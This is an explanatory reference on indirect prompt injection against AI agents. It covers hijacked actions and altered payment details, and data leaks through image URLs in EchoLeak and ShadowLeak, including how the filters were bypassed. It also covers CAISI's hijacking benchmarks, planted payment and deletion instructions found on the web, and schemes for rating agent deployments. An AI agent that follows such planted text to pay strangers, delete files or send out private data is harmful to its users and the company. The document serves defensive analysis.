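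The customer asked about a parcel, but text planted in the ticket led the agent to change her account instead. Planted text can also change a detail of an action the user did request. Suppose the shop's bookkeeper asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $2,400. The agent looks up the supplier's bank details and retrieves a planted email announcing a new account number. It then pays the right amount for the right invoice, but sends the money to a stranger's account.

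For years, criminals have sent human bookkeepers emails that contain false information but no commands. A model that never obeys planted instructions could still be deceived by such an email.

Checks that catch a hijacked action often miss an altered value. If the shop lets the agent use only the tools a task needs, a question about a parcel can't lead to an account change. But paying an invoice needs the payment tool, so the same limit doesn't protect the bookkeeper from an altered value. Restricting tools barely helped in the Amazon team's disputed-refund case for the same reason.

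Human approval has a similar weakness. Someone who has to approve the account change would probably wonder why a question about a parcel requires it, but the bookkeeper expects the payment and may approve it without checking the account number. Software could compare the number with the one the shop has on file, as long as a planted email can't change the file.

Attackers on the public web have tried both hijacking an agent's actions and changing the details of actions its user requested. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two sites that the security company Zscaler reported in July 2026. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam. A developer looking for documentation hasn't asked the agent to pay anyone, so a payment would be a hijacked action. The other site impersonated a cryptocurrency service. An agent that treated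 it as the real service would do the task its user requested, but with the wrong site.

### Disclosure through images and links

A system that only reads private data and answers questions can still take a privileged step by showing that data to an outsider who has no authority to see it. Its answers can also send data out even if the model has no tool for sending anything.

When a chat window displays an answer that contains an image, it fetches the image from the web address in the answer. That address can include other text, such as a customer's order number, which whoever runs the server can read in its log. The chat window sends this data even though the model has only written text. A link can carry data in the same way, but somebody has to click it. An agent that browses the web can also send data just by opening a page, so a browsing tool that a company lists as "read-only" may still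 send data out.

The version of the shop's assistant that answers questions has no tools for payments or accounts. But a planted ticket could still make it leak customers' addresses if it can see them and its chat window loads pictures from any website.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses an employee's emails and files to answer questions. The security firm Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. An outsider sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business text but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email together with internal documents. Its answer included an image address containing confidential data, and the employee's app sent that data out when it loaded the image.

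Microsoft already had several protections: a detector for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which the app could load images. Aim Security got past all of them, the last by sending the request through one of Microsoft's own services, which was on the list. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, but the attack didn't require that ability.

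The attack's discoverers called it "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click anything, though they did have to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email. The answer might show what looked like a broken image, but the email included an instruction not to cite it, so the employee had little reason to suspect anything.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software flaws. According to the advisory reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. These scores measure potential rather than actual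 harm, and Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and open a web address containing that data. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There was no public evidence of victims in this case either.

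The data in EchoLeak left through the employee's app, where the employer might detect the request. In ShadowLeak, it left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring could have no record of it.

Private data can also reach the wrong person without leaving the company. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by RoyChowdhury and colleagues in which Copilot revealed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document.

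These cases count against the claim by Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani that a browser AI that can only summarise is low-risk. That may be true of an assistant that sees only public pages and can't load anything from outside, but a summariser that reads a company's mail is riskier. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a later laboratory test by Forcepoint's Ben Gibney, in which hidden text in emails manipulated a summariser that had no safeguards.

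### What an average success rate hides

InjecAgent, an early benchmark published in 2024, divided attacks on agents into those that harm the user directly and those that steal private data. AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released the same year, simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and online banking. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the benchmark measures both how well agents do their users' tasks and how well they resist attacks, so an agent that refuses everything doesn't score well overall.

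In each AgentDojo scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task encounters text that directs it to do a separate, malicious one. This design is well suited to studying hijacked actions, but it provides much less evidence about altered values, where the agent keeps working on the user's task.

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used AgentDojo to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model and tried them on other office tasks, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings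 without being adapted.

CAISI also compared five malicious tasks of very different gravity:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger;
- downloading and running a malicious program;
- sending a stranger a code for logging in to an account;
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day;
- emailing the user's five largest cloud files to a stranger, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

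The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely by task. It was high for the malicious program and low for the theft of files. The low rate may understate the harm, because that task has several parts. An agent that emailed the files to the stranger but never sent the ransom demand would presumably count as having resisted the attack.

When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%. Four attacks that always work and one that never does would give the same average, so a company would want to know whether the one that fails is the harmless email or the ransom.

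An average can even rank two models the wrong way round. Suppose the shop tests two models with one attack that sends a harmless email and one that exports the customer database, at the $5 million loss assumed earlier. All the rates are invented:

| Model | Sends the harmless email | Exports the database | Average success rate | Expected loss if an attacker tries each once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
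| A | 99% | 1% | 50% | $50,000 |
| B | 0% | 20% | 10% | $1,000,000 |

Model B looks five times as safe by the average and would cost the shop 20 times as much.

An attack can take control of an agent without causing the intended harm. Zhou and colleagues measured the harm separately, as the "harm completion rate". They planted text that led a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to call a malicious tool, and recorded whether the intended harm then occurred. In tasks built on Wikipedia and Google Maps, a tool designed to delete an important file did so 100% of the time. A tool that returned a false security alert made the agent abandon its task 83% of the time in the Wikipedia tasks and 67% of the time in the Google Maps tasks.

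The deletion was the more serious harm and the more reliable one, probably because the tool's own code deleted the file as soon as the agent called it. The false alert worked only if it misled the model. Once the model has made the call, its judgement can no longer prevent the harm. The samples are tiny, and the percentages are consistent with five of six runs and six of nine. The attacker in this test had supplied the tool and planted text in its description. Someone who can only write a support ticket is in a much weaker position, so the figures apply mostly to companies that install tools from strangers.

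Current models do far better on the developers' tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in CAISI's, but the headline results are averages across scenarios. Opus 5's 0.2% failure rate for a single attempt covers 28 scenarios. If each had the same number of attacks and all the failures occurred in one scenario, its failure rate would be 5.6%.

### Coding agents that run commands

The malicious program in CAISI's list matters most for coding agents, many of which can run commands on a developer's computer. In the previous section, planted text led a model to suggest a malicious package, and the developer installed it. An agent that can run commands may install the package itself.

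When an agent can run commands on a developer's computer, the distinction between a hijacked action and an altered value is less clear. The action is always "run a command", and the value is the text of that command. Installing a package, deleting a folder and uploading a file all go through the same tool. A list of the agent's tools would have one entry, "run commands", which covers nearly everything the developer's account can do on that computer.

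AgentDojo originally did not test whether planted text could get an agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address. CAISI added this test, giving the agent a command line on a simulated user's computer. It also added tests for mass data theft and automated phishing, and frequently got the agent to follow the planted instructions in all three areas. Running an untrusted program is particularly serious because the program can do things that the agent has no tool for.

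Coding agents also have good reasons to read strangers' web pages, such as looking up how a library works. The payment scam that Zscaler found targeted these lookups. Its site looked like genuine documentation for a Python library, but the library was fake, according to *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (Paganini, 2026).

### Planted text on the public web

Three companies have reported finding planted instructions on real websites. Google's April 2026 post is the broadest. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for common phrases from known attacks. It then used its Gemini model to classify whether each passage was out of place, and had people check the results.

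Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. Unit 42, for example, opens its report on planted text with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in it. A search for instructions addressed to AI would find this notice, although it is meant to prevent an attack.

Many of the instructions that remained were pranks, such as changing an assistant's tone. Others asked for extra context in summaries, promoted a business or tried to keep AI agents away. One page lured agents to another page that never finished loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several sites with commands to delete all of a user's files. Google judged that the deletion attempt it examined was unlikely to succeed. Most of these authors seemed to be experimenting or joking.

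Google gives no absolute figures for the 32% rise in malicious cases mentioned earlier, so the count could have risen from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The search also relied on known phrases, so it would miss an attack in unfamiliar wording.

Forcepoint's ten examples look more alarming at first. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes the page with the $5,000 PayPal payment, another that directs donations to a payment link, and a third with a command to delete what appears to be a backup folder. He calls the $5,000 instruction a "weaponized payload" because it is so specific.

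Several of the others are hard to take seriously. One page asks for a poem about corn, and another wants the word "cows" repeated in summaries. A page that asks for a secret key also tells AI assistants not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. Its author may have been trying to stop contestants from cheating. Several sites share a template, which Sewani sees as a sign of organised tooling, but people could also have copied it from each other as a joke.

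Sewani documents ten pages containing instructions, but he doesn't document any agent carrying them out or anyone losing money. His evidence therefore doesn't support his conclusion that in every case "a real-world action executes".

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* has stronger evidence of criminal intent, because the two sites it describes impersonated legitimate services and their operators had manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find them. Zscaler went further than Google and Forcepoint by testing the payment page on 26 models, four of which paid. This shows that the page could work on some models with a payment tool, but not that it had worked on any agent outside the test.

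The difference between attempted manipulation and actual losses can disappear as a story spreads. SC Media described the two sites as attempts to manipulate agents. But the summary of an OECD incident database entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. The summary is marked as AI-generated. A researcher who counted such entries as thefts would overstate the damage.

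### The shortage of documented losses

The main cases differ in who planted the text and how far the attack got:

| Case | Who planted the text | Evidence that it worked | Evidence of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's crawl | Website authors | None given | None given |
| Forcepoint's ten pages | Website authors | None given | None given |
| Zscaler's payment page | Scammers | Four of 26 models paid in a test | Losses claimed in an AI-generated summary |
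| EchoLeak | Researchers | Worked on the real product | None known |
| ShadowLeak | Researchers | Worked on the real product | None known |

Researchers carried out the attacks that clearly worked on real products, while the text that strangers planted on the web was mostly crude. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that planted text is a minor threat, promoted by companies that sell protection against it. Google's crawl gives this view some support, because it found few advanced attacks even though researchers had published working methods for stealing data in 2025.

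The sceptical reading is more convincing for payments than for disclosure. Someone whose agent sends $5,000 to a stranger will probably notice and complain, as Alex Rivlin did about $768. If planted pages regularly emptied accounts, there should be some well-documented victims by now. Deleted files are also hard to overlook. But an employee whose data leaked through an image might never find out, and an attack like ShadowLeak might leave no trace in the company's own logs.

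The provider of a hosted service can detect attacks on a flaw in it more easily than customers can. Microsoft's report of no known attacks through EchoLeak is therefore stronger evidence than a lack of reports from customers, though Microsoft also has an interest in there being none.

Altered values may also be under-reported because they can be mistaken for ordinary fraud. If the shop's bookkeeper discovers that $2,400 went to the wrong account, the shop will probably record it as invoice fraud. Nobody would connect the payment to planted text unless they checked which email the agent had read before paying.

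Losses may also not stay rare. Google argues that attackers weigh effort against reward, and that until recently even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably. It expects more attacks and more sophisticated ones, because more capable agents make better targets and attackers can use agents to automate their own work. This is a forecast, but the Instagram takeovers show how quickly attackers can exploit an assistant with real authority once they find an easy method.

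Google's crawl also excludes most social media and anything behind a login, so it couldn't have found the email in EchoLeak or a ticket in the shop's support system. An attacker targeting a particular company has more reason to plant text in places like these than on a public web page.

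## Published schemes for rating deployments

A company has to rate its AI systems by their design and use, because too few losses have been documented to rank them by the harm they have already caused. Several organisations have published schemes for doing this. Some schemes check whether a system combines certain properties, while others calculate a score or sort systems by their purpose or by how independently they act.

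### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all of the following:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data.

An agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send information out can follow a planted instruction to send that data to an attacker. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft. A company can check for them without knowing how often its model follows planted text, which is useful because measured rates vary so much. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

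Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He counts loading an image or showing a link to click as external communication, so the Copilot assistant in EchoLeak had all three, although it couldn't send email. A company that counted only email tools would have concluded that it had just the first two.

A single tool can supply all three properties. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that let an agent read private code, read public issues that anyone can file, and propose changes that outsiders could see. He notes that vendors usually fix such leaks in their own products by closing the outgoing channel, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources.

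The trifecta test is narrow. The version of the shop's assistant that decides refunds reads tickets and order records, but it outputs only a verdict to the payment software, so it cannot send data to a stranger. It therefore passes the test, even though the planted ticket makes it cause wrong refunds. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft and that agents with tools face other, "even nastier" risks.

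The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal to forbid the full combination until models resist injection better, and suggests this may suit higher-risk uses. It also warns that such limits can make agents less useful. For example, an email agent that reads only messages from known senders can't help with a new customer's first enquiry.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to harmful actions. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

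- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a customer's account. A new session starts with an empty record, so the model no longer receives text from the previous one. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not run autonomously and needs at least a person's approval or some other reliable check.

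Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new emails, searches the inbox and sends replies. A spam email tells it to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one property prevents this:

| Property removed | Change to Email-Bot | Why the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only emails from trusted senders, such as close friends | The spam never reaches the model |
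| B | It runs in a test environment without real data | It has nothing valuable to send |
| C | It can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The messages don't reach the attacker |

These changes depend on details that are easy to get wrong. A close friend might forward a scam email or lose control of their account. Meta also describes an internal coding agent that filters its sources by author, but this filter would not block an untrustworthy customer message that a trusted employee had pasted into a wiki page.

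The limit to one session creates a similar gap. An agent without sensitive access might read the web and save a summary. A week later, an agent with access to the payment system reads that summary as an internal document. Neither session appears to have all three properties, yet a stranger's text has reached an agent with access to the payment system. To apply the rule properly, the company would have to keep treating the summary as untrusted.

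Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, an agent could research something on the web, permanently lose the ability to communicate externally, and then gain access to internal systems. This prevents a leak, but the web text is still in the agent's record. Unless the agent also loses the ability to change those systems, planted text could still lead it to delete a file.

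Of the five versions of the shop's assistant, only the acting version has the whole trifecta, assuming none of the others can load images or links from outside. The Rule of Two also applies to the deciding version, because the payment software is a sensitive system and a refund changes state. These two versions have the largest expected losses in the invented figures, so the rule works fairly well here.

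The rule allows the answering version, though. Meta states that the rule does not protect against "lower consequence outcomes" such as misinformation in an agent's response. A bad restaurant tip has minor consequences, but a wrong drug dose can seriously harm a patient. A hospital assistant that reads web pages and answers nurses' questions, with no access to records or other systems, might have only property A, in which case the rule would allow it to operate without supervision.

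### Is it safe to change state without sensitive access?

The original diagram for the Rule of Two labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison liked the rule but objected to using this label for systems that combine untrusted input with the power to change state, because they can cause harm even without access to private systems or data. He added that making an exception for this pair would undermine the rule's simplicity.

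Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B may change things, but nothing that matters for its user's security. His example was an agent confined to a sandbox, where its actions can't affect real systems. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Suppose the shop has an agent that reads the web and posts on the shop's public social media account. A planted page could lead it to announce twelve-month returns to every customer. Under Ayzenberg's clarification, the shop's account is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. Someone reading the rule quickly might count only A and C, because the agent has no private data.

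The clarification gives the right answer here, but it makes the properties overlap. Any agent that can change something important now counts as having B as well as C. For changes of state, the rule then means that untrusted text should never alter anything important without supervision. This is good advice, but to follow it a company must first decide which systems are important, and the rule gives little help with that.

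An AI system in a sandbox can still cause harm if people use its output elsewhere. A coding agent that reads public manuals and writes code in a sandbox with no passwords can do little harm there, but a developer may copy its code into the shop's software, where a planted flaw would run next to customers' data.

The harm can also fall on people other than the agent's user. Meta gives the example of a research agent that has no private data but can fill in forms and send many requests to any website. Planted text could make it flood a small charity with fake bookings. Ayzenberg's definition covers systems that matter to the agent's user, so it would exclude the charity's booking system. Combining untrusted input with the power to change state is therefore safe only if the changes stay inside the sandbox and nobody uses the results elsewhere.

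Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice because the alternatives have done so badly. He cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which researchers adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them over 90% of the time, although most of the defences had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. This is a good reason to limit what an agent can do instead of trusting a filter. It does not show that companies following the rule lose less, and neither Meta nor Willison offers evidence on that.

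### The AIVSS score

A pass-or-fail rule can't tell a company which of ten failing systems to fix first. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has developed a score from 0 to 10 for this purpose, called AIVSS. Version 0.8 appeared in March 2026. It starts with a flaw's score under CVSS, a widely used standard for rating software flaws, and raises it according to what the agent can do:

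AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

- B is the flaw's base score under version 4.0 of CVSS.
- F is the sum of ten factors that describe the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1.
- T, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97.
- M, the mitigation factor, is 1.00 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection. The default is 1.00.

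The term 10 − B is the difference between the maximum score and the base score. The factors and the threat multiplier determine how much of that difference is added to the base score.

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | It has no tools, or can only read | It has broad tools with high authority |
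| Language | It accepts only structured inputs | Ordinary language directly drives its planning and tools |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its environment drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary widely and safeguards are weak |
| Opacity | Logs explain every action | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It keeps memories across sessions |
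| Identity | It always uses one account | It can take on different roles or move between customers' systems |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It takes part in complex coordination with other agents |
| Self-modification | Its configuration never changes | It can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

Suppose the same flaw, with a base score of 5.0, affects two versions of the shop's assistant. The drafting version has a lasting index (persistence 1), uses ordinary language only to find information (0.5) and varies within limits (0.5), so F is 2. The acting version has few restrictions. It scores 1 on eight factors and 0.5 on multi-agent and self-modification, so F is 9. With T at 0.97 and M at 1.00, the scores are:

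- Drafting: 5.0 + 5.0 × 0.2 × 0.97 = 5.97, which rounds to 6.0.
- Acting: 5.0 + 5.0 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 9.365, which rounds to 9.4.

Scores of 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical, so the flaw is Medium in the drafting version and Critical in the acting version. When most of a score comes from the factors, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by removing tools or adding human oversight, because fixing the underlying flaw would achieve little. The scheme agrees with the argument that harm depends on what the output can do, but it is not independent evidence for it, because OWASP built that assumption into the formula.

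### Problems with the formula

In practice, the two versions of the assistant would probably not both have a base score of 5.0. CVSS already includes damage to other systems, and OWASP tells assessors to count every system the agent can reach through its tools. The tools factor then counts the same reach again. If this reach raised the acting version's base score to 7.0, its final score would rise from 9.4 to 9.6.

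The change is small because the factors can add less as the base score approaches 10. The tools factor therefore has almost no effect on the scores of the most serious flaws. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gets an agent with code-generation tools to infect a company's internal systems. The base score is 9.4, the factors add up to 9 and the final score is 9.9. Changing the tools factor from 1 to 0 still gives 9.9. A company that removed those tools would have to recalculate the base score to get a lower final score.

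All ten factors have equal weight. If the shop let its drafting version act without approval, autonomy would rise from 0 to 1 and the score from 6.0 to 6.5. If staff kept approving every reply but the shop stopped keeping useful logs, opacity would rise from 0 to 1 and the score would also rise to 6.5. Poor logs make an attack harder to investigate, but a system that acts without approval can send wrong refunds to customers.

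The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score by 0.67 for strong protection, so even the worst possible agent scores at most 6.7, which is Medium. Partial protection limits the score to 8.3, so no flaw can be Critical. Protection counts as partial even if nobody has tested it under realistic attack. A company could therefore move an agent from Critical to High by adding an unproven filter, the kind of defence that the adaptive attacks often beat.

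OWASP chose 0.67 as the minimum because it doubts that any protection can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour, and it calls the value provisional. This minimum is reasonable for a filter but too pessimistic for a good gate. In the shop's example, a check that catches 95% of wrongful account changes removes 95% of the expected loss, but the minimum lets the score fall by only a third.

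The scores are also ordinal. They rank flaws without measuring the distance between them, so a score of 9.4 does not mean 57% more harm than 6.0. OWASP warns against averaging scores and advises companies to treat all scores within a band as equal, which gives a flaw at 7.0 the same priority as one at 8.9 but a higher priority than one at 6.9. The formula still adds and multiplies factor scores as though they measured exact amounts, even though a 0.5 for memory and a 0.5 for tools have no common unit.

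Small scoring judgements can change the severity band. In another example, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate results. The base score is 2.1 and the final score is 7.1, which is High. OWASP gives this assistant 1 for self-modification because its goal shifts during the conversation, but under OWASP's own criteria a 1 is only for an agent that can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code. With a 0 instead, the final score would be 6.3, which is Medium.

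This example shows an advantage over the Rule of Two, since an assistant with no tools can still get a high score for misinformation. But most of that score comes from features such as memory and opacity, not from what readers do with the answers. An assistant that recommends restaurants and one that gives drug doses would get the same uplift if they had the same design and base score.

OWASP also scores a case in which a disgruntled employee with high privileges poisons the RAG database that a public relations agent relies on, and the agent leaks internal company data. The score rises from a base of 5.8 to 8.9. The base score is low partly because the employee needed so much access. At the shop, anyone can file a ticket, so a similar flaw would have a higher base score.

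The ten worked examples have base scores from 2.1 to 9.4 but final scores from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven are rated Critical. An agent used to extort a chief executive scores 9.3, while one that shuts off a city's water supply scores 9.2. Both are Critical, so OWASP's advice would give them the same priority, and a company would need more guidance to decide which to fix first. OWASP is also developing a decision-tree method for companies to use alongside the scores.

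### Levels of autonomy

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud business, distinguishes an agent's agency from its autonomy. Agency is what the agent has permission to do, and autonomy is how freely it can act without a person. AWS combines the two into four scopes and illustrates them with an agent that arranges meetings:

| Scope | What the agent can do | Meeting example |
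|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Read and advise | It suggests free times and a person makes the booking |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Make changes that a person approves | It proposes a time and sends the invitation after approval |
| 3. Supervised agency | Act alone once a person starts it | It books the best time itself |
| 4. Full agency | Start tasks and complete them alone | It reads in meeting notes that people agreed to meet, and books a time |

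The matrix is easy to apply to this agent, but it doesn't fit the version of the shop's assistant that decides refunds. That assistant has little agency, because it can only approve or refuse a refund, but a great deal of autonomy, because nobody checks its decisions. AWS acknowledges that agency and autonomy can differ, but its scopes raise them together, from none to limited, high and full. If the shop chose scope 2 because the assistant's powers are limited, it would be assuming an approval step that doesn't exist.

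In EchoLeak, Copilot changed nothing, so it would probably belong in scope 1, the lowest, even though it could leak confidential data.

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* states that scope 4, which includes agents that start their own tasks, "brings the most risk". These agents are a reasonable concern because an attacker doesn't have to wait for somebody to ask the right question. A planted email could take effect as soon as it arrived. But an agent that switches off the lights in an empty office could be in scope 4, while an agent that can delete a customer database might be in scope 3 because a person has to start it.

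The chip maker NVIDIA bases its levels on how predictable a system's steps are. At level 1, each step passes its output to the next in a fixed order, so developers know the complete flow of data in advance. At level 2, the model can choose whether or how to call tools, but only at fixed points. At level 3, it can decide freely when to call tools and can revise its own plan.

The version of the assistant that makes the decision is at level 1, because it always retrieves text, produces a verdict and passes it to the payment software. A research agent that chooses its own searches but can read only public pages is at level 3. Ranking the two by level would put the assistant that pays out money below the agent that can't. Blockchain News' *Exploring Security Challenges in Agentic Autonomy Levels* reports that NVIDIA doesn't equate higher autonomy with higher risk, and that risk often depends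 on whether a system's tools can perform sensitive actions.

The levels are more useful for estimating how hard it is to find every path from planted text to a privileged step. The deciding version has only one such path, which a developer could draw on paper. For level 3, NVIDIA recommends taint tracing, in which software tracks which data came from an untrusted source.

### Ratings by impact and purpose

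*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) proposes rating individual attacks by the risk to the person using an assistant. The method adapts ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars, which combines how feasible an attack is with how badly it would affect road users. The researchers applied their version to three assistants that run on Google's Gemini and demonstrated 14 attacks in five classes, all triggered by ordinary requests such as asking about emails, meetings or shared documents.

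The attacks included spam, disinformation, deleting calendar events, stealing emails, controlling home appliances and locating the user. Rating each attack separately allows for differences that the Rule of Two ignores. For example, a user can re-enter a deleted calendar event but can't take back their location once a stalker has it. The method can also cover harm from false statements, because disinformation is one of the attacks.

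Assessors can rate only the attacks they have thought of. They also have to estimate how feasible each attack is, and a new model or a more determined attacker could soon make that estimate wrong. A company that adds a tool to its assistant would need to work out what new attacks the tool allows before relying on the old ratings.

National cyber agencies have given more general advice. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's cyber security centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom suggest that organisations also consider simpler options for repetitive tasks. These include dropping low-value processes, which may be less risky than giving them to an agent. AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes the guidance as putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment"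 ahead of efficiency.

The shop's staff can restore a wrongly changed email address if they notice in time, but they can't undo a leak of the customer database. The Rule of Two treats both incidents as sensitive access combined with an external effect or a change of state, and AIVSS has no factor for whether anyone can undo the damage.

The European Union's AI Act classifies many systems by their purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, assessing whether people are creditworthy and setting prices for life or health insurance. The recruiter's CV scorer is therefore high-risk even though it has no tools, while the shop's acting assistant, which can change customers' accounts, is not on the list.

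This makes the Act better than the technical schemes at identifying decisions that can seriously affect someone's life, but a poor guide to what planted text could do through tools. When the European Commission considers adding a use to the list, it must take into account how many people the use could harm and how easily someone could correct the outcome. Companies don't repeat that assessment for each deployment, so two recruiters can be in the same class even if one rejects ten people a year and the other 100,000.

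The table compares the schemes by whether they take account of the authority behind a step, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people or systems it affects (breadth), gates, and the harm done when readers believe a false answer:

| Scheme | What it measures | Authority | Reversibility | Breadth | Gates | Wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | Whether an agent can leak private data | Only to read and send data | No | No | No | No |
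| Agents Rule of Two | Whether an agent combines three risky properties | Yes, but only as present or absent | No | No | Yes, if it has all three properties | No |
| AIVSS | How serious a flaw is in a particular agent | Yes, partly counted twice | No | Partly, as damage to other systems | Yes, through autonomy and mitigation | Partly, but not what readers do |
| AWS's scopes | Permissions and human oversight | Roughly | No | Roughly, as the number of systems | Mainly human approval | No |
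| NVIDIA's levels | How predictable the steps are | No | No | No | No | No |
| Threat ratings in *Invitation Is All You Need!* | Risk to a user from specific attacks | Through the impact | If the assessor includes it in the impact | Little, because they focus on the user | If they make an attack less feasible | Yes |
| EU AI Act | The purpose of a system | No | Only when choosing listed uses | Only when choosing listed uses | Little | Only within listed uses |

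## How to classify a deployment by its worst reachable step

None of the published schemes fully covers authority, reversibility, breadth, gates and wrong beliefs together. The procedure and four classes below are meant to cover all five. They are original to this reference and draw on parts of those schemes and on the shop example. No organisation has adopted them, and nobody has tested whether using them reduces a company's losses.

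### The tracing procedure

1. List every source that an outsider can write to, including text that outsiders write and employees copy.
2. Trace each source to every privileged step that it can influence.
3. For each of those steps, write down whose authority it uses, whether anyone can undo it and how fast, how many people one planted text can reach, and which gates stand in the way.
4. Give the deployment the class of its worst reachable step.

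The list in step 1 depends on who wrote the text, not on who may edit the file. A help page that quotes a customer's message belongs on the list, even though only the shop's staff can edit the page.

Step 2 is usually quicker to do backwards, because the shop has thousands of tickets but only a handful of privileged steps. A developer can start at each privileged step, look up what the software reads just before it, and ask who could have written that. Wherever a model reads the text, the developer should assume that the model follows it, as David C recommends. A path continues even if the text changes form, so a summary of a planted ticket is still on the path.

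Fixed software narrows a path when it passes on only part of the model's output. In the version of the shop's assistant that decides refunds, the payment software accepts only a verdict and an amount. A planted ticket can change who gets a refund and how much, but it can't make that software send an email.

NVIDIA already recommends a version of this tracing for its most autonomous systems. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how planted text can enter an agent's memory, files, databases or retrieval store and come back in a later session.

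The acting version of the assistant has at least three privileged steps that a planted ticket can reach:

| Step | Whose authority | Can anyone undo it? | Whom one ticket can reach | Gates | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a delivery to another day | The customer's | Yes, until the van leaves | Customers who ask about deliveries | None | 2 |
| Email order details to someone | The shop's | No | The same customers | None | 3 |
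| Change the email address on an account | The account holder's | Only if somebody notices before a thief uses the account | The same customers | None | 4 |

The change of address is the worst of the three, so the deployment is in class 4.

A step counts as reachable unless a gate comes before it. A gate is either fixed software that blocks the step whatever the model produces, or a person who is known to reject wrong requests.

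### The four classes

| Class | What the output does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Informs a person who decides | A summary of a complaint for a member of staff |
| 2 | Makes a change that someone can undo | A new delivery day |
| 3 | Spends money, discloses data or makes a change that nobody can undo | A refund |
| 4 | Alters code, permissions or memory that later steps rely on | A new address for password resets |

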